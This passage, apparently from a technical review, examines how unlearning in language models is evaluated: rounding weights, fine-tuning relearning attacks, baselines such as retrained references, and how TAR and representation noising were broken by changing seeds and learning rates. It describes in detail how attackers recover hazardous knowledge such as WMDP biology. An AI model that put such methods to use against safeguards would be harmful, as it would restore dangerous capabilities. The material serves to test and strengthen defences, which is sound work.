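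Their results don't show the benefit they claim either. On the news data, after rounding to four bits, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training scored 49.5 on questions about the forgotten articles. Adding the extra loss gave scores from 47.4 to 53.1, depending on the settings, and the original model scored 54.4. With the setting they single out, the model had hardly unlearned before rounding, scoring 54.7 against the original model's 64.4.

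KUDA withstands rounding much better. On news, its score for questions about forgotten articles stayed below 1 at every precision, and its score for retained ones fell only from 53.1 to 49.1. Fang and colleagues also tested it on WMDP. On Llama-3.1-8B, four-bit rounding lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 25.5% on the biology questions and from 60.6% to 52.9% on MMLU. Zephyr-7B and Qwen3-8B also showed no recovery, and their MMLU scores fell less.

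*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that four-bit rounding raised the score of MASC, another 2026 method, from 19.4 to 28.8 on questions about forgotten news, but lowered it from 30.9 to 25.5 on questions about the novels.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, unlearned with LoRA and merged the added weights into the model before rounding. With gradient ascent and the penalty, their model scored zero on questions about the novels both before and after four-bit rounding, while its score on retained material fell from 62.2 to 50.3. The models they unlearned without LoRA didn't recover either, so these results don't show that LoRA prevented recovery. One of those models, unlearned using gradient ascent with retain training, still scored zero on continuing the novels at four bits, whereas Zhang and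 colleagues had seen a rise to 17.9 with the same combination.

Some people keep LoRA weights separate from the model instead of merging them. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that rounding these added weights to four bits raised a gradient-difference model's score on forgotten TOFU facts by a factor of 18.9. Merged models behaved differently, so the tester should round a model in the form people will run.

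### Passing at four bits and failing under fine-tuning

Rounding moves each weight to the nearest allowed value, regardless of what the weight contributes to the model's knowledge. It restores a forgotten fact only if it happens to cancel the change that suppressed the fact. An unlearning method can prevent this by making larger changes, or by spreading them over more weights, without removing the fact. Fine-tuning is a more flexible test because it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and it can undo either kind of change.

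Results for NPO suggest that rounding can miss knowledge that fine-tuning recovers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), four-bit rounding raised an NPO model's score for questions on MUSE from 2.1 to 30.3, but its score on WMDP was 0.28 at every precision. Yet Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning an NPO model on some of WMDP's biology facts brought back the others. The two experiments used separately trained models, so the comparison is imperfect. Xu and colleagues ran both tests on one model, which passed at four bits and failed under fine-tuning, but it had also lost most of its general abilities.

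Rounding the weights can fail to reveal knowledge that is recoverable even without changing them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the method of choosing words from the model's predicted probabilities affected the recovery of private information about individuals far more than quantization did.

Fang and colleagues tested KUDA with rounding, prompts and an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. KUDA's four-bit scores show that its changes survive rounding. They did not test it with fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether the knowledge would return after training on a few hundred related facts.

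## Choosing the model to compare against

After four-bit rounding, one of Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models scored 50.1 out of 100 on questions about the news articles it should have forgotten. A tester can't tell from that score alone how much knowledge came back, because a model retrained without the articles also scores well above zero. Fine-tuning can also raise the score even if no knowledge was hidden, by teaching the model the facts, teaching it to answer in the test's format, or repairing general damage from the unlearning. The tester needs scores from other models to rule out these explanations.

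### Chance and the score before the test

Guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average, and with 157 questions it could plausibly score 30%. A model can also beat 25% without knowing any of the facts, for example by favouring the longest option, so chance is often too low a baseline.

Another option is to compare the unlearned model with itself before the test, but the gain depends on how far unlearning had lowered the score. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on the Years dataset, the NPO model gained twice as much from fine-tuning as the gradient-ascent model, yet both ended up at about 64%. Xiao and colleagues point out this problem. To check whether their own addition, MCU, made a difference, they saved models with and without it throughout unlearning and attacked every saved version. Among versions with nearly the same score before the attack, those with MCU recovered less.

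### The original model after the same test

The recovery rate that Deeb and Roger use compares the unlearned model with the original after the same fine-tuning, but its lowest realistic value isn't zero. If the original model scores 62% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing still gets

$$\frac{25\%}{62\%}\approx 40\%$$

The floor on the recovery rate is higher when the original model scores lower. Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which would put the floor at 58%. Recovery rates from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

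Subtracting chance from both scores removes this floor. If the original model scores 62%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 55%, or 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Deeb and Roger's main finding, a recovery rate of at least 88%, would therefore still indicate high recovery after the correction. Low recovery rates change much more. A rate of 50% means an accuracy of 31%, which is only 16% of the original's margin.

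### A model that never knew the facts

Subtracting chance assumes that the fine-tuning teaches nothing that helps on the test. A tester can check this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger used the model from before they taught it any birthdays as this control, and it reached at most 31.2%.

Some of the six points above guessing may be luck. The paper's usual procedure keeps the best of 36 scores, which tends to exceed 25% even if the model knows nothing. The unlearned models had the same advantage, so 31.2% is a fairer baseline than 25%. If the original model scored close to 100%, then measured from that baseline, at most about 6% of the knowledge came back after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answer.

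Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, ran a similar control on TOFU and got a more worrying result. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so can't have known its invented authors. They made ten multiple-choice questions about each author, 2,000 in all, then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. A tester who saw that rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

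Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU, but the experiment doesn't show what Phi-1.5 learned. It may have learned patterns in how the right options are worded, or become better at multiple choice in general. Unless the split kept each author's questions together, some held-out questions were also about authors in the fine-tuning data. In any of these cases, the tester should measure recovery from the control's score rather than from 25%.

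The scoring method also affects the result. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retained data and then scored WMDP's biology questions in two ways. When they showed the model all four options and took the most probable letter, accuracy tended to return to the original model's level. When they showed only the question and compared the probabilities of the four answer texts, it did not, especially for NPO. They conclude that such tests are inconclusive. But learning the format isn't enough for a model to pick the right letter, so a high letter score still needs an explanation. Applying the same fine-tuning and scoring to a model that never learned the biology would show whether the fine-tuning data could account for the score.

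Feng and colleagues also warn that a prompt can carry answers into a model. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 biology questions. Each question has four options, so encoding one answer takes two bits, and encoding 55% of the answers takes about $1300\times2\times0.55=1430$ bits. A 100-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. To show that this might matter in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to memorise the answers and used it to search for a prefix. That prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers, or it may have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Searching for a prefix with the ordinary model would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

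They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. This is sensible, but nobody has a good way to measure how much information fine-tuning data adds. Sometimes the amount is obviously too small to matter. Feng and colleagues cite Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on five retained examples and raised its biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

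A single control model may also be unrepresentative. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar data without those facts. When one model is picked at random from each group, the one that learned the facts has the higher ROUGE score only 79% of the time. With the truth ratio, the two models are in the expected order 95% of the time. A tester who has the compute should train several controls and use a score that separates them from models that know the facts.

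### Normalised recovery

A retrained reference is a better control than a model that merely lacks the facts, because it has learned everything in the retain set and can use it to guess. Normalised recovery places the unlearned model on a scale from the reference to the original:

$$\text{normalised recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{unlearned}}-S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{reference}}}$$

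Each $S$ is a score after the same recovery test. A value of 0% means the unlearned model did no better than the reference, and 100% means it did as well as the original.

Zhang and colleagues rounded all three models to four bits. On questions about the forgotten news, the original scored 54.4, the reference 36.0, and the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training 50.1. Dividing 50.1 by 54.4 suggests that 92% of the knowledge was there. Normalised recovery is lower:

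$$\frac{50.1-36.0}{54.4-36.0}=77\%$$

For continuing the Harry Potter novels word for word, the same method scored 17.9, against 85.3 for the original and 13.6 for the reference:

$$\frac{17.9-13.6}{85.3-13.6}=6\%$$

The reference's own ratio is 16%, so the plain ratio of 21% indicates less recovery than it appears to. Here are both measures for the other methods, again at four bits.

| Method | News questions, plain ratio | News questions, normalised | Continuing the novels, plain ratio | Continuing the novels, normalised |
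|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 66% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 92% | 77% | 21% | 6% |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 94% | 81% | 89% | 86% |
| NPO | 47% | −58% | 8% | −9% |
| NPO + retain training | 94% | 84% | 77% | 73% |
| NPO + penalty | 99% | 96% | 83% | 80% |

The 6% applies only to reciting the text. On questions about the novels, the same model's normalised recovery was 76%, so it could answer much of what the original could. A tester should report each measure separately.

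The comparison models also need the same treatment as the unlearned model. Rounding lowered the original's score on those questions from 59.4 to 36.8 and the reference's from 28.9 to 24.1. Comparing the rounded unlearned model with the unrounded original and reference would give 16% instead of 76%.

Normalised recovery becomes unreliable when the original and the reference have similar scores. On the news questions, their scores are 18.4 points apart, so a two-point error in the unlearned model's score changes normalised recovery by 11 percentage points. On the task of continuing the novels, the same error changes it by less than three percentage points.

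Some papers compare gains instead of final scores. Dorna and colleagues divide the reference model's gain from relearning by the unlearned model's gain and cap the result at one. If the reference gains 10 points and the unlearned model gains 20, the result is 0.5. They use this to judge how reliable a score is, not to rank unlearning methods. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies a similar check to models that take images as well as text. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* adds the reference's change to the unlearned model's earlier score and counts how many models end up above or below that sum.

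Gains in score can mislead when unlearning has pushed a model below the reference. On the news questions, rounding raised the score of the model unlearned by NPO without a retain term by 25.4 points and the reference's by only 2.9, but the NPO model still ended well below the reference. Rounding probably repaired some of the damage unlearning had done to the model, whose score on retained articles also recovered only partly, to 27.9 against 46.5 for the rounded reference. For the same reason, the −58% in the table isn't evidence that NPO removed the knowledge.

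Two models can each answer half the questions correctly but get different ones right, so it is worth comparing the unlearned model with the reference question by question. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, criticise evaluations that compare only overall accuracy. They tested whether an attacker could tell unlearned examples from ones the model was not trained on, and concentrated on the most vulnerable examples. For one unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified up to 54% of chosen seven-word sequences while wrongly flagging only 1% of those not used in training.

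*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that if the comparison uses questions from training, an unlearned model can seem closer to the reference model while still keeping some of the knowledge. Its main measurements therefore use reworded questions that appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

### When the reference relearns quickly

A model may need very little data to learn something it has never seen. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) compared image classifiers made to forget a whole class of pictures with classifiers trained without that class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifiers trained without the class began at 0% accuracy on it. An attack that used five real pictures raised their accuracy to 39.6%, averaged over ten choices of class. Features learned from the other 99 classes were apparently enough to recognize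 many pictures from the missing one.

After the same attack, models unlearned with a method called SalUn went from 0% to 41.1%, hardly more than the reference, a model with no knowledge of the class. Without that comparison, the rise would look like a serious failure. Another method, Bad Teacher, reached 88.3%, which the reference's score can't explain. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the references reached only 4.2% and the SalUn models 57.8%, so a tester can't borrow the reference's score from another dataset.

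Dehghani and colleagues also devised an attack that needs no images. It generates random points in the network's internal representation space, labels those the model is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains only the last layer. The reference models recovered even more under this attack, reaching 46.7% on CIFAR-100.

Since an attack could raise accuracy on the forgotten class by ruining everything else, they combine the gain on that class, $R_f$, with a score for preserving the others, $R_r$, which is one minus any loss of accuracy on them:

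$$RS=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},\qquad \Delta RS=RS_{\text{unlearned}}-RS_{\text{reference}}$$

The subtraction correctly uses a reference trained without the same class, but the main table gives only the largest $\Delta RS$ among the classes. For unlearning by fine-tuning on retained data, the largest value on CIFAR-100 with the five-picture attack is +0.08, even though average accuracy on the forgotten class reached 26.3%, compared with 39.6% for the references. The worst case is useful for a security audit, but a tester comparing methods should also report the average.

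If the reference model relearns almost everything, its score approaches the original's and the test can no longer distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Testers can prevent this by using less data or fewer steps, or by choosing facts that the data can't help the model learn, such as random birthdays.

### When the unlearned model recovers less than the reference

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made one set of image-generating models stop drawing the digit 1, using the handwritten digits in MNIST, and another set stop drawing male faces, using the celebrity photographs in CelebA. They then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps on 20 images of the kind it had been made to forget, and measured how much the share of such images in its output changed. Dividing this change by the change in a retrained reference model gives a ratio, which is 1 if the model relearns at the same pace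 as the reference.

For UNO, Mandal and Gottwald's method, the ratio was 0.27 on MNIST digits and 1.36 on CelebA faces. Across all the methods they tried, it ranged from 0 to 0.32 on the digits and from 1.33 to 1.53 on the faces. They conclude that the models had unlearned the digit but still contained information about the faces.

The conclusion about the faces is reasonable, since faster relearning than the reference's suggests that something was left over. The conclusion about the digit is weaker, because unlearning may have trained the models to avoid drawing a 1, and a model that has never seen a 1 has no particular tendency to avoid it. Fine-tuning would then have to undo that avoidance first, even if everything needed to draw a 1 is still in the weights. Damage to the model can also slow relearning. Gradient ascent had the lowest ratio on MNIST, exactly zero, and left a model that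 produced unrecognisable images. Each ratio also comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so small differences between methods mean little.

An unlearned model that recovers less knowledge than the reference meets the standard of Siddiqui and colleagues, but only for the attack tested. It would be worth continuing the fine-tuning to see whether the model later overtakes the reference.

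### When there is no retrained reference

Mandal and Gottwald had no reference model for their largest model, an ImageNet generator, because training one from scratch cost too much. For the same reason, testers of large language models usually have to use substitutes.

The closest substitute is a model trained on data filtered to exclude documents about the forbidden topic. It can be smaller than the model under test if the tester also has an original model of the same small size, as Shilov and colleagues did with their Wikipedia models. If the filter misses relevant documents, the reference model learns some of the topic, so normalised recovery comes out too low and the unlearning looks better than it is. If the filter also removes neighbouring subjects, the reference model is worse than it should be at guessing answers and at learning, so the unlearning looks worse than it is.

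An older model can also be used for comparison if its training ended before the facts existed. Phi-1.5, for example, was trained before the facts in TOFU were written. Such a model controls for what the fine-tuning data teach, but it may learn faster or slower than the model under test because it differs in size and general ability.

The tester can run a simple control without a second model by adding questions with made-up answers, such as birth years for invented people, in the same format as the held-out facts. If fine-tuning on T raises accuracy on the real facts to 55% but leaves it near 25% on the invented ones, the model hasn't merely learned the format. This control doesn't show how many of the real answers a model could guess from other knowledge, so the real facts still have to be independent and their wrong options plausible. With those precautions, the tester can use the original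 model's score after the same fine-tuning as the ceiling and the score on the invented questions as an approximate floor.

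## Setting the budget, searching the settings and reading the curve

A fair comparison gives every model the same fine-tuning, but the tester still has to decide how much. In early work on image classifiers, in 2019 and 2020, Aditya Golatkar and colleagues instead measured *relearn time*, how long a model must be fine-tuned to learn the forget set again. If an unlearned model relearns the forget set much faster than a model that never saw the data learns it, some of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model's weights.

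Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, note that earlier studies measured this time in seconds, which depends on the hardware. Counting steps avoids that problem, but one step can cover 8 examples or 800, and the learning rate affects how far each step moves the weights. For one unlearned model described below, 510 steps at a low learning rate raised accuracy by less than two points, while about 66 steps at a higher rate raised it by more than 30.

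### What goes into a budget

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) attacked their models for 500 steps, usually with 64 examples per step, for a total of 32,000 examples. One of their forget sets has 7,558 samples, so the model went through it at least four times. Another has 598,933, so the same 500 steps covered only about 5% of it. Reporting only the number of steps leaves out this difference.

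The number of different examples limits what the data could teach the model. The total amount of text determines the cost:

$$\text{total tokens}=\text{tries}\times\text{steps}\times\text{batch size}\times\text{tokens per example}$$

With 256 tokens per example, one 500-step attack uses about 8 million tokens, and forty tries use about 330 million. If only one of the forty tries succeeds, the attacker has still run the other 39, so the tester should report the compute used by both the successful run and the whole search.

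Evaluators also have to state in the budget whether the attack changes all the weights or uses LoRA, because the two need different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues ran LoRA at the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$. Others have used rates from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ for LoRA, so an attack at Tamirisa and colleagues' lower rates may not show what LoRA can recover.

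*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares claims about a safeguard's durability to the security rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know the rating doesn't cover longer attempts or other tools. A claim that a model resists relearning needs to state similar limits.

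### Summarising a relearning curve

*Distance Is Not Enough* reports enough measurements to draw a rough relearning curve. The experiment took Llama-3.2-1B models that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's authors and fine-tuned them on the forget and retain sets together. The score is *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once it has the beginning. A score of 1 means the model produces the whole answer without being given any of it. "Pruned" is the paper's own method, which sets selected weights to zero.

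| Passes over the data | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| Average height of the curve | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The last row is the area under each curve divided by ten, with straight lines between the measured points.

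After one pass, the NPO and pruned models score within 0.07 of the reference, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that little knowledge was left. After ten passes, the gaps are 0.46 and 0.39. The reference has also learned a good deal by then, because the fine-tuning data contain the answers. A final score therefore depends heavily on when fine-tuning ends, and it means little without the reference's score at the same point.

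The number of passes needed to reach a threshold depends just as much on which threshold is chosen. On the same straight lines, the reference takes about eleven times as long as the NPO model to reach 0.1, but only 2.4 times as long to reach 0.3. The first ratio is so large partly because the NPO model started at 0.085, close to 0.1.

Shilov and colleagues avoided an arbitrary threshold by using the loss of a model trained on all the data, and counted the tokens needed to match it. This target is meaningful, but reaching it can take a lot of training, and there is no token count to report for a model that stalls just short of it.

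The area under the curve uses every measurement, though it still depends on where the curve ends. Tran and Woo propose a version of it called *relearning convergence delay*. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error at each step:

$$\text{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[E(\theta_t)-E^*\big]$$

Here $E(\theta_t)$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps, and $E^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. A larger sum means slower relearning.

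The sum also grows with the error at the start. Suppose the excess error begins at $e_0$ and shrinks exponentially at rate $r$. The sum is then approximately

$$\int_0^\infty e_0\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{e_0}{r}$$

If two models relearn at the same rate but one starts with twice the excess error, that model gets twice the delay. An unlearning method can therefore raise its score by damaging the model. In Tran and Woo's experiments, SalUn had a high delay on TinyImageNet, but it also lowered accuracy on retained training pictures to 57%, compared with 93% for a retrained model.

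Tran and Woo found that the ranking of methods changed little across three learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, but changed more when they switched the optimiser and the task. Adding noise to the weights during unlearning tended to lengthen the delay in image classifiers, which they fine-tuned with plain gradient descent. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned with the optimiser Adam, the noise shortened the delay slightly, from 538 to 524 for one method and from 530 to 525 for another. They tested only image models, so it is unknown how well the measure works for language models.

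Because no single summary replaces the full curve, a tester can plot the curves for the unlearned model, the original and the reference (or a substitute) together, with tokens on the horizontal axis, and look for the point where the unlearned model is furthest above the reference.

### The same models at different learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how much the learning rate matters. They took models from ten earlier methods and fine-tuned each at several rates with AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam. Each run ended when accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%, when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled, or after 510 steps.

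The table shows most of their results. Each cell gives the average number of steps over three runs, with the average final accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy before | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of language memory | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
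| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
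| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | – | 510 (47.6%) | 126 (61.8%) |
| Untouched Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, TAR appears to work, because accuracy barely changes in 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, accuracy passes 60% in about 66 steps. For all ten earlier methods, accuracy passes 60% at one or more learning rates. The number of steps may also explain why TAR resisted the attacks in Che and colleagues' tests, where the best attack reached only 36%, since their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps.

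The 60% threshold doesn't measure recovered knowledge alone, though. The untouched model scored only 48.2% before fine-tuning, while other teams measured about 70% for the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompt or the scoring probably lowered the untouched model's score, and 10 to 93 steps of fine-tuning raised it above the threshold. An unlearned model could likewise gain several points just by learning how to answer.

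Comparing each model with the untouched one helps correct for this. At $5\times10^{-6}$ and above, TAR needed three to seven times as many steps as the untouched model, so it slowed relearning considerably but didn't prevent it.

The model trained on filtered data also passed 60%, and it is the closest in the table to a model that never learned the material, so passing 60% doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. How fast a model learns is better evidence. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the filtered model was still below 50% after 510 steps, whereas TAR had passed 60% after 66. This comparison is rough, because the unfiltered version of the filtered model learns little at rates below $10^{-5}$, which suggests that the filtered model may also need higher rates than Llama does.

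The successful runs all have final accuracies close to 60% because they ended there, so these figures don't show how much higher accuracy could have risen. A low step count also doesn't always mean fast relearning. Rosati and colleagues tested their own method, SpecDef, as well, and those runs ended after 10 steps because fine-tuning had ruined the model, not because the model had relearned the biology.

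### How TAR passed 26 attacks

TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning method that pushes the model's representations of forbidden text towards random vectors. It then runs 750 rounds of a second kind of training. In each round, the program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps. It measures how uncertain the attacked model is about other forbidden text, then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that a similar attack would leave the model more uncertain. The full objective is

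$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low when the attacked model is uncertain, and $\lambda$ sets how much resistance counts against utility.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version with 26 attacks. Average accuracy afterwards was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the original model. Making the model resistant also lowered its accuracy on retained subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

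The 26 attacks were very similar. They all ran for 500 steps and used three learning rates, two of which TAR had trained against. Four of the attacks used Adadelta or gradient descent with momentum, optimisers that usually need far higher rates than the $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$ in these tests, so those four may have been unable to recover anything from any model. If they left RMU at its starting score of 31.2%, the other 22 must have averaged about 71%, the original model's level. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the highest score matters more than an average that includes attacks with no chance of success.

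An attack that combined retained and forbidden text had broken an earlier version of TAR, reaching 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, after which the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch such weaknesses. It also suggests that TAR's resistance depends on training against similar attacks, and they found more variable results with LoRA and with some unfamiliar learning rates.

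According to Qi and colleagues, the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps. They reran three of those attacks on the released model with the original code, for 1,000 steps each, using five random *seeds* per attack. Seeds are the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples. Changing the seed was enough to make the defence fail.

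Tamirisa and colleagues then traced part of the problem to a bug. A data-loading library had replaced their seeds with a default one, so the test attacks used example orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they fixed the bug, the model resisted the attacks fairly consistently for 500 steps, but the results at 1,000 steps varied with the seed. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

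Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of representation noising meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions. The original test never shuffled the fine-tuning data, so every run was identical. With shuffling, at two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one without the defence. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) had already reported this sensitivity. At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, the defence held for three passes over the data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. The main results used a third seed, and the paper left out averages over seeds because of this sensitivity.

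Results also changed when Qi and colleagues used different training software for the same attack, slightly altered the fine-tuning settings, or reworded the prompt template in the final measurement. Testers make most of these choices without thinking of them as part of the attack.

The learning rate alone can't explain why TAR failed so quickly for Rosati and colleagues. They broke it at $3\times10^{-5}$, which lies between two rates at which Tamirisa and colleagues found that it mostly withstood attack. The two experiments used different versions of Llama 3, and may also have differed in their data or TAR training.

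### Attacks that can't recover anything

*Distance Is Not Enough* varies the attack on the TOFU models one setting at a time. With AdamW and one pass over the data, changing only the learning rate gives these scores:

| Learning rate | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | RMU model's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.581 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.584 |
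| $10^{-5}$ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.587 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.592 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.550 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.445 |

A tester who tried only the lowest or the highest learning rate would think RMU had worked. Fine-tuning hardly changes the model at the lowest rate, and at the highest it damages the model too much to show what knowledge remained after unlearning. The tester could recognize the damage from the drop in utility, but would have no similar sign that the lowest rate was too low.

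The comparison of optimisers is of limited use because they all ran at the same learning rate, $10^{-4}$, which was already too high for AdamW. Gradient descent left RMU's score at 0.035, with or without momentum, but it might have recovered the knowledge at a much higher rate. AdamW rescales each update so that its size is close to the learning rate, whereas plain gradient descent multiplies the rate by the raw gradient, which may be tiny. Adafactor's low recovery scores are also uninformative, because it cut the RMU model's utility to 0.274 and every other model's by about half or more. Adagrad raised RMU's score to 0.597 without harming utility.

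Each optimiser needs its own learning-rate search, because a rate that works well for one can work badly for another. Rosati and colleagues used Muon, a newer optimiser, on a model unlearned with erasure of language memory. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, accuracy was only 29% after 765 steps, whereas AdamW passed 60% in about 25 steps at the same rate. Muon passed 60% in about 316 steps at $5\times10^{-5}$.

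*Distance Is Not Enough* discards any setting that doesn't raise at least one model's score by 0.10 or more. This rule makes sense when the comparison includes an unlearning method that people have already broken, such as RMU. Without one, the rule could throw out a valid test in which every model had lost the knowledge. Deliberately including a model known to contain hidden knowledge is safer. If an attack can't recover anything from that model, the attack's failure on another model isn't evidence of removal.

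The choice of data shows how such a check can change a conclusion. RMU's score was 0.039 after one pass over the retain set alone and 0.038 after one pass over the forget set alone, but one pass over both together raised it to 0.461. The combined set has ten times as many questions as the forget set, so a pass over it took about ten times as many steps. The extra steps can't fully explain the higher score, since a pass over the retain set alone has nine-tenths as many steps as a pass over the combined set. A much smaller mixture, with equal parts of each set, reached 0.087.

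### Searching the settings

*TamperBench* uses a search program to choose the settings. The program tries 40 combinations for each of nine attacks on each of 21 models, 7,560 runs in total. It then keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10% of its original value. Every model, including five with defences such as TAR, had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 within that limit.

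The score measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests, so these results aren't evidence about unlearned knowledge. Testers can still use the same procedure with held-out facts. The results include the worst score across all attacks and the average across malicious ones. The average gives some idea of how much an attacker would have to search.

Without the limit on lost utility, the search can select models that comply with every request but are too damaged to give useful help. In a knowledge test, a damaged model can instead look as though it has forgotten the facts, because it gets questions wrong. A tester should count such runs as failed attacks, not as passes for the unlearning method.

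*TamperBench* measures MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that gets 40% of them right, the standard error is about two points, and the permitted drop is only four points. Using the same questions before and after fine-tuning reduces the error, but a run near the limit could still fall on either side of it by chance.

Many papers that propose unlearning methods still use much smaller tests. The main experiments in *Distance Is Not Enough* vary the data but use only one attack (a single pass with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$) and one seed. For WMDP, the fine-tuning used only retained data, and fine-tuning on such data had recovered almost nothing from the RMU model above. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B fell from 42.9% to 41.7% on the cybersecurity questions after this fine-tuning, which is weak evidence that it would resist a stronger attack. Fang and colleagues published KUDA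 in the same year without any fine-tuning test.

*TamperBench* cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that found a similar gap across the field. Papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other teams attack the same kinds of model, the most resistance they find is to several hundred steps.

Cost is part of the reason. *Distance Is Not Enough* puts its shortest attack at about 30 minutes on one graphics card for a model with one billion weights, and over an hour for one with 14 billion. Forty tries would take 20 hours and at least 40 hours respectively. That is manageable for one model, but a paper that compares ten methods would need ten times as much. (The paper's answer is a score that predicts robustness from the weights without fine-tuning.)

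A tester with a small budget can start with a model known to hide knowledge and raise the learning rate in large steps, from one that changes almost nothing to one that ruins the model. The tester can then try the rates in between on the model under test and use the rest of the budget for longer runs and more seeds. The best rate may differ between models, as it did for RMU and NPO in the table above, so the tester shouldn't narrow the range too far.

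### Seeds, error bars and the choice of the best run

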